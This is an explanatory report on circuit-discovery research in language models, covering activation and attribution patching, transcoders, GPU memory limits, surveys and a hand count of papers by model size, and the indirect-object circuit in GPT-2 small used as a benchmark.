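# Which model sizes circuit-discovery research studies, and why

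## What a circuit study does and what it needs from a model

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on a given task. Circuit discovery is any procedure, manual or automatic, for finding one. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a neural network computes its output. Most published circuits in language models come from models much smaller than the ones companies sell, largely because of what a circuit study involves. A few companies have traced circuits in their own larger or commercial models.

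### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is usually measured by how many it has (M for million, B for billion). GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124M parameters, while the largest publicly downloadable models have a trillion or more. Because the meanings of "small" and "large" change every year or so, this report uses four size bands: under 1B, 1B to 10B, 10B to 100B, and above 100B parameters.

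Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Researchers call the intermediate values activations and the running list at each token position the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the state of that stream as the sum of the starting list and everything the layers so far have added to it. Circuit work is feasible because a researcher can pull one component's contribution out of this sum and study it separately.

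Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions. An MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the list of numbers at that position to a greater width, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original width. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

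In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat one pass through the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, and an edge connects two components when one's output feeds the other. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. To test a candidate circuit, they replace the activations outside it with averages from other sentences and check whether the model can still do the task.

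### One patching experiment, step by step

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task has a simple solution, which is to output the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small is good at this, scoring the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time on 100,000 such sentences.

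To find which parts of the model produce a behavior, researchers use activation patching. They replace one internal value with its value from another input and measure how the output changes. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for researcher Neel Nanda's free library TransformerLens, includes an example. The clean prompt begins with "After John and Mary went to the store" and ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the right answer is "John". The corrupted prompt is the same sentence with John as the giver, so the right answer is "Mary". The notebook measures the output by the logit difference, which is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities.

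On the clean run the logit difference is 4.276, which makes "John" about 72 times as probable as "Mary". The software stores the activations from this run. On the corrupted run the difference is −2.738, and "Mary" is now about 15 times as probable as "John". The patched run uses the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen layer and position the software overwrites the residual stream with the stored clean value, and the model computes everything after that point as usual. If the overwritten value carries the information about who gave the milk, the answer should swing back towards "John". The notebook scores the swing as

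recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a logit difference. The denominator is 7.014, so a patched logit difference of 0.769 would count as a recovery of 0.5. Zero means that the patch changed nothing, and one means that it restored the clean result in full.

Each patch tests only one place, so the notebook repeats the patched run for all 12 layers and all 17 token positions (one of them a start marker), or 204 runs for one pair of sentences. In the early layers, only the position of the giver's name matters, because no other word differs between the sentences. Around layers 7 and 8, attention heads move the information to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* also patches each of the 144 heads in turn and averages the results over eight prompts. About ten heads stand out, compared with 26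 in the full circuit of Wang and colleagues.

The conclusions a patch supports depend on its direction and on how the input is corrupted. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying clean values into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a name, swapping it for another and adding random noise to it, on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The two methods picked out different sets of heads, and neither came close to recovering the whole known circuit. They prefer swaps because noise seems to push the model into internal states that ordinary text does not produce. They also concluded that finding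 the full circuit had taken extensive manual inspection and a more targeted form of patching, so an automatic sweep is only a first step even on this well-behaved task.

### Faster estimates and finer units

Attribution patching estimates the results of the sweep instead of running it. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda runs the model once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted one, then makes one backward pass to compute the gradient of the logit difference with respect to every activation. The estimated effect of a patch is the clean activation minus the corrupted one, multiplied by that gradient and summed. GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. The three passes of attribution patching take about as much compute as four runs, which makes it some 30,000 times faster. But the method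 relies on the output changing linearly with the activation. This approximation is decent for something small like one head's output and poor for a whole residual stream, and Nanda recommends the method for finding candidates to check with stricter tests.

Heads and MLPs are also coarse units, since a single MLP takes part in many unrelated computations. A transcoder is a separate network that researchers train to imitate a model's MLP layer using features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The paper uses this transcoder to compute an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced other features and the output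 on one prompt.

Such a graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The transcoder is also an imperfect substitute for the model's MLPs. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer test model with the largest transcoder they had trained for it, the top next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. To address this, they add the missing part back as error terms for each prompt they study, and they alter features in the original model to check whether the effects agree with the graph. They developed the method for use on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model (one that a company serves to customers).

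### The weights and the memory to hold them

All of these methods need the model's weights, or parameters. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but only the developer holds those of a closed-weight model. An outsider who sends a closed-weight model text and gets text back cannot store or overwrite its activations, even with a large computing budget.

A researcher who has the weights also needs enough memory to hold them on a GPU, the processor that runs these models. The memory needed is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At the common 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model needs 2 GB per billion parameters. The table compares this with the memory of an 80 GB GPU.

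| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | 80 GB GPUs needed for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| 124M | 0.25 GB | 1 (0.3% of its memory) |
| 2B | 4 GB | 1 (5%) |
| 8B | 16 GB | 1 (20%) |
| 70B | 140 GB | 2 |
| 405B | 810 GB | 11 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 |

Storing the weights at 8 bits would halve these figures but slightly alter the model being studied. Circuit work raises them again, partly because the clean run has to keep its activations. According to the TransformerLens tutorial, keeping all of them can become impractical with larger models or longer texts. A transcoder also adds parameters of its own, and a cross-layer transcoder adds many more because each feature needs a separate list of numbers for every layer it writes to. The smallest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained had 300,000 features. By their equations, one with that many features for GPT-2 small,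 whose residual stream is 768 numbers wide, would have about 1.7B parameters if the features were spread evenly over the layers, which is fourteen times as many as GPT-2 small itself.

Comparisons by size need caution because companies often do not publish parameter counts for their production models. Anthropic has not given one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, so outsiders cannot place it in a size band with any confidence.

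The other caution concerns mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In these models, many layers have a set of parallel networks, called experts, in place of a single MLP, and each token passes through only a few of them. A trillion-parameter model may therefore use only some tens of billions of parameters per token. It then needs only as much computation per token as a much smaller model, but it still needs memory for all its parameters because the next token may use any of the experts. The size bands use total parameters. Even for models without experts, the total can depend on which parameters are counted. TransformerLens lists GPT-2 small at 80M, apparently because it leaves out the table that turns tokens into numbers.

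### Software, repeated runs and human time

Ordinary software for running a model returns only its output. TransformerLens attaches a hook to every activation, which lets a researcher's own code read or change the value there, and NNsight offers similar access. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that both are designed for users who know how language models look in code. Researchers don't need their own hardware with enough memory for the model, because the National Deep Inference Fabric hosts open-weight models on shared hardware and runs the experiments that users send to it. Lincroft and colleagues had thirteen philosophy graduate students, none with a background in machine-learning research, examine the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B in this way.

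Attribution graphs also require a trained transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues warn that training a cross-layer transcoder can be expensive and take significant effort up front, though it can then be used for any number of prompts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making the graphs on popular open-weight models. The PyPI listing for a later offshoot of that library, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, names ready-made transcoders for models from 270M to 27B parameters and notes that the 2B version of Google's Gemma 2 is workable on a GPU with 15 GB of memory. A group that cannot afford to train a transcoder has to choose a model that already has one.

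Circuit studies also need many repeated runs. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts, which for 144 heads means 72,000 patched passes for each combination of settings. Edges are far more numerous than heads. *Beyond Patching* (2026) counts around 10,000 in GPT-2 small, and Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts over 79,000 in Gemma 2 2B, with each head split into four nodes. Sun compared circuits across 64 types of addition problem. Patching every edge directly for all 64 would take more than five million runs, even with a single pair of prompts for each type. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied attribution patching to edges, which keeps the number of passes the same however many edges there are, although each pass still takes more compute in a bigger model.

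Human time is harder to estimate. In March 2025 Anthropic estimated a few hours per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. Older circuit analysis, in which people work out what each attention head does, has typically taken several researchers and substantial time, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). Barez and colleagues expect larger models to take longer, because the relevant computation may be spread over more of the model.

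Language models have begun to do some of this work. *ADAG* (2026) automates both grouping features and describing what each group does. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model short descriptions of the features in a graph and had it sort the features into groups, which people had done by hand. Its groups were as interpretable as human ones by automated measures. On questions about capitals that require an intermediate step, the model recovered a group for that step in 97 of 100 prompts. The researchers then annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text without human grouping and used a language model to pick out the ones worth a person examining.

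## Counts of the models that papers study

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) has some of the most useful figures on which models interpretability researchers study. It surveyed 184 papers to show that researchers needed easier access to big models, which the group's own tools, the NNsight library and the National Deep Inference Fabric, are meant to provide. The group had a reason to promote those tools, but it published the survey's data and code, so others can check it. The data stop in 2024 and cover interpretability research of all kinds. A hand count of 19 papers from June 2025 to November 2026 is smaller and rougher, but it covers only circuit work and runs almost to the present.

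### The survey of 184 papers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues started from the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability research by Ferrando and colleagues. They dropped surveys, tutorials and anything else without experiments on a model. They also dropped papers from before 2019 and papers that studied only closed-weight, custom or non-transformer models. This left 184 papers, or 45% of the list. For each, they recorded the largest open-weight model it studied.

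They first measured how capable those models were, using scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, the largest model scored under 40%. Only a few papers studied models that scored 70% or more. Two recent ones used Yi-34B and Qwen 2 72B, which are capable for their size but still trailed Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open-weight model at the time.

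Researchers had few capable models to download before 2023, which explains part of the gap, according to the survey. Better models were available from 2023 on, but most papers still used weaker ones.

For each period, the survey also compared the median size of the models in the papers with the median size of released open-weight language models, using data from the research group Epoch AI. The median released model was 2.7 times as large as the median studied one in 2019-2020 and 10.3 times as large by 2024.

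This ratio can grow because released models get bigger, because studied models get smaller, or both. Some gap would appear even if every researcher picked the newest model available, since a study takes months and developers keep releasing bigger models in the meantime. However, the survey classifies each paper by its largest model, so a paper that does nearly all its work on GPT-2 small and runs one check on a 7B model counts as a 7B paper. The typical experiment therefore probably uses a smaller model than these medians suggest.

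### What the survey leaves open

The survey takes all its papers from one review published in 2024, so it omits any paper the reviewers overlooked. Its figure for 2024 probably reflects only part of that year's work, because the review came out before the year ended.

The survey does not separate circuit papers from other interpretability papers, so most of the 184 may not be about circuits. Some may be about probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. Probing needs far fewer runs than a patching sweep, so circuit papers may use smaller models than interpretability papers in general.

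The survey excludes closed-weight models, so it omits some of the largest models anyone has studied, including the ones that companies examine in-house. It also omits the tiny transformers that researchers train for a single experiment, because it excludes custom models. The survey's counts therefore don't measure how much circuit work companies do on their own models, or how much of the field works on models smaller than GPT-2 small.

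A few models, mostly relatives of Google's BERT, had no MMLU score on either of the leaderboards the survey used, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimated their scores from those of models with similar parameter counts. If any of these models appear in the papers since February 2023, their estimated scores affect the 60.6% figure but not the size ratio.

Size bands also track changes in model size more reliably than the 40% line does, because newer models score higher than older ones with the same number of parameters. Google reports just over 50% for Gemma 2 2B, for example. If someone repeated the survey on papers from 2026, the share below 40% could fall sharply even if nobody had moved to a bigger model.

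### Nineteen circuit papers from June 2025 to November 2026

The hand count started with 31 papers. Most came from searching the preprint server arXiv for "circuit discovery", "patching" and "circuit tracing", and a few came from other leads. The count includes only the 19 papers with an identified model. This sample is not random and favours papers that use the field's own vocabulary, and 17 of the 19 date from 2026. Like the survey, the count classifies each paper by its largest model. For 11 papers, that size is a minimum because they may also use larger models.

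Three papers are in the under-1B band, and all three study circuit-discovery methods themselves. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses GPT-2 small and a four-layer model without MLPs, as well as InterpBench, a set of small transformers whose circuits are known in advance. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to remove edges from GPT-2 small one at a time, on twelve behaviours. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examines how much circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M vary between prompts and between templates.

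Twelve papers fall in the band from 1B to 10B parameters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is near the bottom of the band. It extracts 75 circuits from five Pythia models between 70M and 1.4B. Pythia is a family of models that the nonprofit EleutherAI released for research. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) studies models of about 1B.

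Three papers use Gemma 2 2B. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) compares it with GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on the IOI task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) includes both its base and instruction-tuned versions. *CodeCircuit* (2026) builds attribution graphs to judge whether the model's code is correct.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) covers models from three families, including SmolLM3-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images and text.

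The largest models in the other five papers in this band have 7B to 9B parameters. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares three Pythia models with three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, up to 7B. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) covers models from a purpose-built 51M model to OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7B total parameters, 1B of them active per token. *ADAG* studies Llama 3.1 8B, as does *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), whose tracing method *ADAG* adopts. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on models up to 9B.

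Only two papers study models larger than 10B parameters. *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studies four models, the largest being Microsoft's 14B Phi-4. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) studies visual reasoning in the 26B and 31B versions of Gemma 4.

The model sizes in the last two papers have not been established. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses GPT-2 and OLMo, a family from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, studies models that the company trained with most of their parameters fixed at zero.

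In the table, "≥" marks a minimum and a dash marks an entry the count did not establish. Ablation means switching a component off, usually by setting its output to zero or to an average.

| Paper | Models | Largest | Method | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* | GPT-2 small, four-layer model, InterpBench | ≥124M | Search over edges and heads | – |
| *MechRL* | GPT-2 small | ≥124M | Learned edge removal with patching | – |
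| *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* | GPT-2, Pythia-160M | ≥160M | Separate circuits for single prompts | – |
| *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* | Models of about 1B | ≥1B | Attention patterns, then ablation | – |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 1.4B | 1.4B | Edge-by-edge patching | Academic |
| Franco and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B | 2B | Tracing what causes attention | Academic |
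| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | Gemma 2 2B and others | ≥2B | Gradient estimates | – |
| *CodeCircuit* | Gemma 2 2B | ≥2B | Attribution graphs | – |
| *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* | SmolLM3-3B, Llama 3.2 3B, a third family | ≥3B | Head-by-head screening | – |
| *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* | Gemma 3 4B | ≥4B | Attribution graphs | – |
| Venkatesh | Pythia, 160M to 6.9B; Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | 7B | Head ablation | Academic |
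| Xu | 51M model, GPT-2 copy, Pythia, OLMo, OLMoE | 7B | Attention patterns, then ablation | No affiliation given |
| *ADAG* | Llama 3.1 8B | ≥8B | Attribution graphs of neurons | – |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | ≥8B | Attribution graphs of neurons | – |
| Yin and colleagues | Several | 9B | Sparse regression | Mixed |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and 8B, Phi-4 | 14B | Head and path patching | Academic |
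| *Matching Object or Relation?* | Gemma 4 26B and 31B | ≥31B | Head patching and ablation | – |
| *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* | GPT-2, OLMo | – | Activation patching | – |
| *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* | OpenAI's own sparse models | – | Pruning | Industry |

In the 17 papers with a model size, the largest model studied has under 1B parameters in 3 papers (18%), 1B to 10B in 12 (71%), and 10B to 100B in 2 (12%). The median is 3B. The largest model in any of the papers has 31B parameters, about a thirtieth as many as a trillion-parameter open-weight model.

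These shares are imprecise. Even if the 17 papers were a random sample, finding none that studies a model above 100B would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share as high as 16%. Some of the listed sizes are also minimums, so a paper listed at 2B or 8B could belong in a higher band. Updating the 10.3 ratio would require the sizes of the models that developers released in 2025 and 2026, which this count does not include.

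Still, the concentration between 1B and 10B fits findings from related research. In their review, Barez and colleagues report that researchers mainly use models of roughly 1B or 2B to validate sparse autoencoders before scaling up. Sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders, rebuild a model's activations from features.

### Larger models, coarser or less direct measurements

Classifying papers by their largest model doesn't show how much work was done on each model. The most exhaustive experiments in the count tend to be on the smallest models. Xu trained the 51M model six times from different random starting points, tested every copy's circuit, and found that each copy used different heads for the same task. Xu writes that doing this above 1B would cost too much, and reports a circuit in only one trained model at 7B.

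The unit of analysis also changes with model size. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges one by one when patching shows that they have little effect on the output. Their largest model, Pythia-1.4B, is also the largest in the count for which a paper clearly searched the whole graph this way. Papers on larger models mostly estimate effects from gradients, work with whole heads, or measure something other than the effect of patching an edge.

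Nguyen and colleagues, for example, patched only attention heads and left out the MLPs. They then used path patching, which isolates the influence of one component on another, but only between heads picked out in the first sweep. This let them measure some connections directly without patching every edge. The circuits they report therefore contain only attention heads, and the paper does not show what the MLPs contribute to the same reasoning.

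*Matching Object or Relation?* also patches one head at a time in Gemma 4 26B. Heads are a convenient unit at this size because they are few enough to test individually, and most heads in this model had negligible effects. The paper then switches off the three heads with the strongest effects in both the 26B and the 31B model, and compares the result with that of switching off three random heads.

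Attribution graphs offer finer detail on models with 2B to 8B parameters, but the papers that use them also limit what they analyze. *CodeCircuit* ran on a single GPU, kept at most 8,192 features per graph and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters. *ADAG* avoids training a transcoder by using neurons instead of transcoder features, and it keeps only neurons whose attribution passes a threshold.

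Franco and colleagues avoid patching by working backwards from an attention head to find which earlier components caused it to attend where it did. Their method needs only one pass through the model and no second prompt. Yin and colleagues also avoid patching, by recording activations over many inputs and fitting a sparse linear regression to find a small set of earlier components that predict each later one. This takes little compute, but it relies on observation alone. They present the result as a map of dependencies and do not claim to recover the exact causal effect of every edge.

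Circuit discovery has no hard limit on model size. Yin and colleagues note that an earlier method, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, had already been applied to the 13B version of Code Llama in 2024. But circuit papers on 14B and 124M models often report different kinds of object, and a count by model size doesn't show that difference.

### The same few families

GPT-2 appears in six of the 19 papers, counting a copy that Xu lists as trained on newer text. Pythia and Gemma each appear in five, and Llama appears in four. At least one of these four families appears in 16 of the papers. Qwen and OLMo appear in two each.

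Papers concentrate nearly as strongly on particular models. Three of the five Gemma papers use Gemma 2 2B, and three of the four Llama papers use Llama 3.1 8B. Ten of the 19 papers use at least one of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and the original GPT-2. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses these three models and Qwen2.5 0.5B. Its designers chose the models partly because they were prominent in the field, and the benchmark gave researchers a reason to keep using them.

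Researchers also use the model families for different purposes. Pythia comes in many sizes trained on the same data, so Bayat Makou and colleagues could compare models from 70M to 1.4B parameters without changing much else. Gemma and Llama models are more capable but make such controlled comparisons harder.

The models are also often old. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023, and Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B both date from mid-2024, so a paper from late 2026 that uses one of them studies a model at least two years old. Familiar models are useful for testing a new method because researchers can compare its results with known answers, but results from these models provide little direct evidence about models trained since. *Matching Object or Relation?* is an exception because it studies Gemma 4 models.

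### Academic and industry papers

Four of the 19 papers (21%) come from universities alone: the Technical University of Darmstadt, the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, the Manipal Institute of Technology and Boston University. One paper (5%) comes from industry alone, and another comes from Lehigh University and IBM Research. Xu gives no affiliation, and the affiliations for the other 12 papers were not established. The academic and industry shares are therefore minimums, too uncertain to show whether one group studies larger models than the other.

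The largest models in the four academic papers have 1.4B, 2B, 7B and 14B parameters. University researchers in this sample can evidently study models well above the size of GPT-2 small, though their largest has only 14B parameters, the second-largest maximum in the whole count. The one industry paper doesn't help with the comparison, because it studies models that OpenAI built to be easy to interpret, not the models it sells. OpenAI found that circuits in these sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality.

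A search of preprints is also likely to undercount industry work, because companies often publish interpretability research on their own websites. For example, Anthropic (2025) added attention to its attribution graphs in a July update on its website, after the original graphs had left attention largely unexplained. The update appeared during the period of the count but is not in the sample.

Companies and outside researchers also work together. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, August 2025) announced a joint post on circuit tracing by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. It is a newsletter from Neuronpedia, a website where people can make and explore attribution graphs. The new model it announced for those graphs was Qwen3 4B, which is in the same size band as the models in most of the papers counted.

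### BERT came first

Researchers relied on a few small models before they began looking for circuits in language models. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed research on how well transformers handle syntax, such as subject-verb agreement. They found 636 candidate articles by searching Google Scholar and following the references in six earlier reviews. After screening, they kept 337, all from before August 2025, and recorded 3,074 results.

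BERT alone accounts for 30% of those results, BERT and its variants together for 58%, and the four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and a multilingual BERT) for 62%. Google released BERT in 2018 in versions of 110M and 340M parameters. It fills in gaps in text using the words on both sides, so unlike GPT-2, it is not designed to write text from left to right.

These percentages, including BERT's 30%, are shares of results, while the hand count above gives shares of papers. The two shares can differ greatly because a study that tests many languages or constructions adds many results. In one part of the review's data, a single study supplied 77% of the accuracy scores for agreement and similar features.

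The timing still supports the comparison. According to Graichen and colleagues, research on syntax grew rapidly soon after BERT appeared and peaked in 2022, the year Wang and colleagues published the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Early studies mostly used models like BERT, while later ones mostly used models that write from left to right. The review does not give BERT's share year by year, but this order suggests that researchers had settled on BERT before circuit studies of language models became common.

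The syntax studies also used different methods. Many compared the probabilities a model gave to correct and incorrect sentences, or trained probes on its activations. Only 19% used methods that intervene inside the model. Graichen and colleagues attribute BERT's dominance to its early release, strong performance and suitability for many questions. A field can therefore settle on a few small models even when most of its work does not require the repeated interventions of a circuit study.

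## GPT-2 small: where new circuit methods are tested first

Researchers tend to test new circuit-finding methods on GPT-2 small first, even though it is far less capable than any model companies sell today. They do so mainly because it contains the best-documented circuit in any language model, which Wang and colleagues found for the IOI task in 2022.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues, at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to explain one natural behaviour from input to output. They chose IOI partly because its solution is simple: find the names, discard any that appears twice and output the one left.

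They then looked for attention heads that carry out these steps, starting at the output and working backwards. For each head, they used path patching to replace its direct contribution to the output with the value from a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" dropped sharply, the head mattered. They found three such heads in layers 9 and 10, then looked for heads that influenced those three, and so on back to the early layers. The 26 heads in the finished circuit fall into seven classes.

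| Class | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | Send the same signal by another route, using the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | At the last word, pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
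| Name mover heads | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name movers are switched off |

Wang and colleagues tested these roles separately. To check that the name movers copy names, for example, they passed a range of names through each head's weights. The input name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

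Surprisingly, switching off all the name movers at once cut the logit difference by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training and so encourages backups. The redundancy makes circuits harder to define, since the heads that matter depend on which others are working.

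### The test the circuit failed

Wang and colleagues set three tests for their circuit. The first, faithfulness, measures whether the circuit can do the task without the rest of the model. When they replaced the other heads' outputs with their average values, the mean logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out much of what the model does. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms for a task, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one of them would look perfectly faithful. The second test, completeness, is meant to catch this by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. For every set of heads K in the circuit C, the gap

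|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small, where M is the full model and F is the average logit difference. Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, Wang and colleagues could only sample them. The gap was small when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, adding one component at a time to K, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. The sets responsible mixed heads from several classes, and most had no obvious interpretation.

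The third test, minimality, checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. The circuit passed: after a suitable set of other heads had been removed, removing each head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. Some heads still contribute little.

The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues did not alter in their main experiments. Switching off any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but switching off all of them left the model unable to do the task. The MLPs therefore do something the published circuit doesn't explain.

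Still, the explanation led to a useful prediction. If the model finds the answer by avoiding repeated names, repeating the right name should cause more errors. Adding a sentence that repeats the right name raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while repeating the wrong name instead gave a rate of 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

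### From finding to answer key

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the most repetitive part of finding a circuit, which is patching connections to see which ones matter. Conmy had also worked on the IOI study.

The ACDC algorithm works backward from the model's output and deletes each edge if patching it changes the output probabilities by less than a chosen threshold.

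To find out whether ACDC worked, Conmy and colleagues needed tasks with known circuits. They took "canonical" circuits from earlier work and treated discovery as a classification problem, with each edge either in the published circuit or not. Varying the threshold gives a curve of correct inclusions against false ones, and the area under it gives the method a single score. Two of the five tasks, IOI and Greater-Than, use GPT-2 small. In Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Here ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 edges, and the hand-found circuit contained all 68. (This edge count is higher than the 10,000 given earlier because it treats each head's query, key and value inputs separately.)

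The scores also depended heavily on the settings. ACDC did poorly on two tiny models built to run known programs when it patched in values from corrupted inputs, but it recovered one of their circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros. On IOI, it did worse when the logit difference determined which edges to keep. Conmy and colleagues concluded that the method was not robust. Researchers can check which settings work best only if they already know the circuit, which they don't when studying a new behaviour.

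*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, another 2023 paper with Conmy as an author, also took the earlier circuits "as a ground truth" for IOI, Greater-Than and a third task, completing Python documentation in a four-layer model. Its method, edge attribution patching (EAP), beat ACDC on two of the three tasks. On the documentation task, however, EAP's estimates correlated only weakly with the actual effects of patching each edge (R² = 0.27). EAP can still be useful, because rough estimates can rank the important edges near the top. But for the same reason, a good match with the published circuit is poor evidence that a method measures effects accurately.

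The paper acknowledges that human-found circuits are imperfect. The published IOI circuit, for example, failed the hardest completeness test and does not explain the MLPs. If a new method correctly finds an edge that Wang and colleagues missed, scoring against their circuit counts that edge as a mistake.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes EAP-IG, a later method that builds on EAP. It averages gradients along a path between the two inputs to make the resulting circuits more faithful.

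### The same tasks in 2026

In July 2026 the company Lexsi Labs released CircuitKIT, a library that gives thirteen discovery algorithms a common interface. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) report that they have run six of the algorithms on models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They have validated the other seven, all relatives of EAP, only on GPT-2 with the IOI task.

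Seth and colleagues blame the habit partly on the need for paired data. Most discovery methods require pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, which are easy to write for IOI but hard to make from ordinary questions and answers. This, they write, has kept circuit discovery "largely confined to the canonical task set". CircuitKIT can generate the corrupted prompt in each pair from a user's own data, and two of its six better-tested algorithms don't need pairs at all.

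*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, from the University of Toronto and McGill University in October 2026, also relies on GPT-2 small, because its experiments required language models with published circuits. Three of its four tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, come from GPT-2 small, and the fourth is the Python documentation task. Memory can't explain the choice, since the experiments ran on nodes of H100s, data-centre GPUs with room for far larger models.

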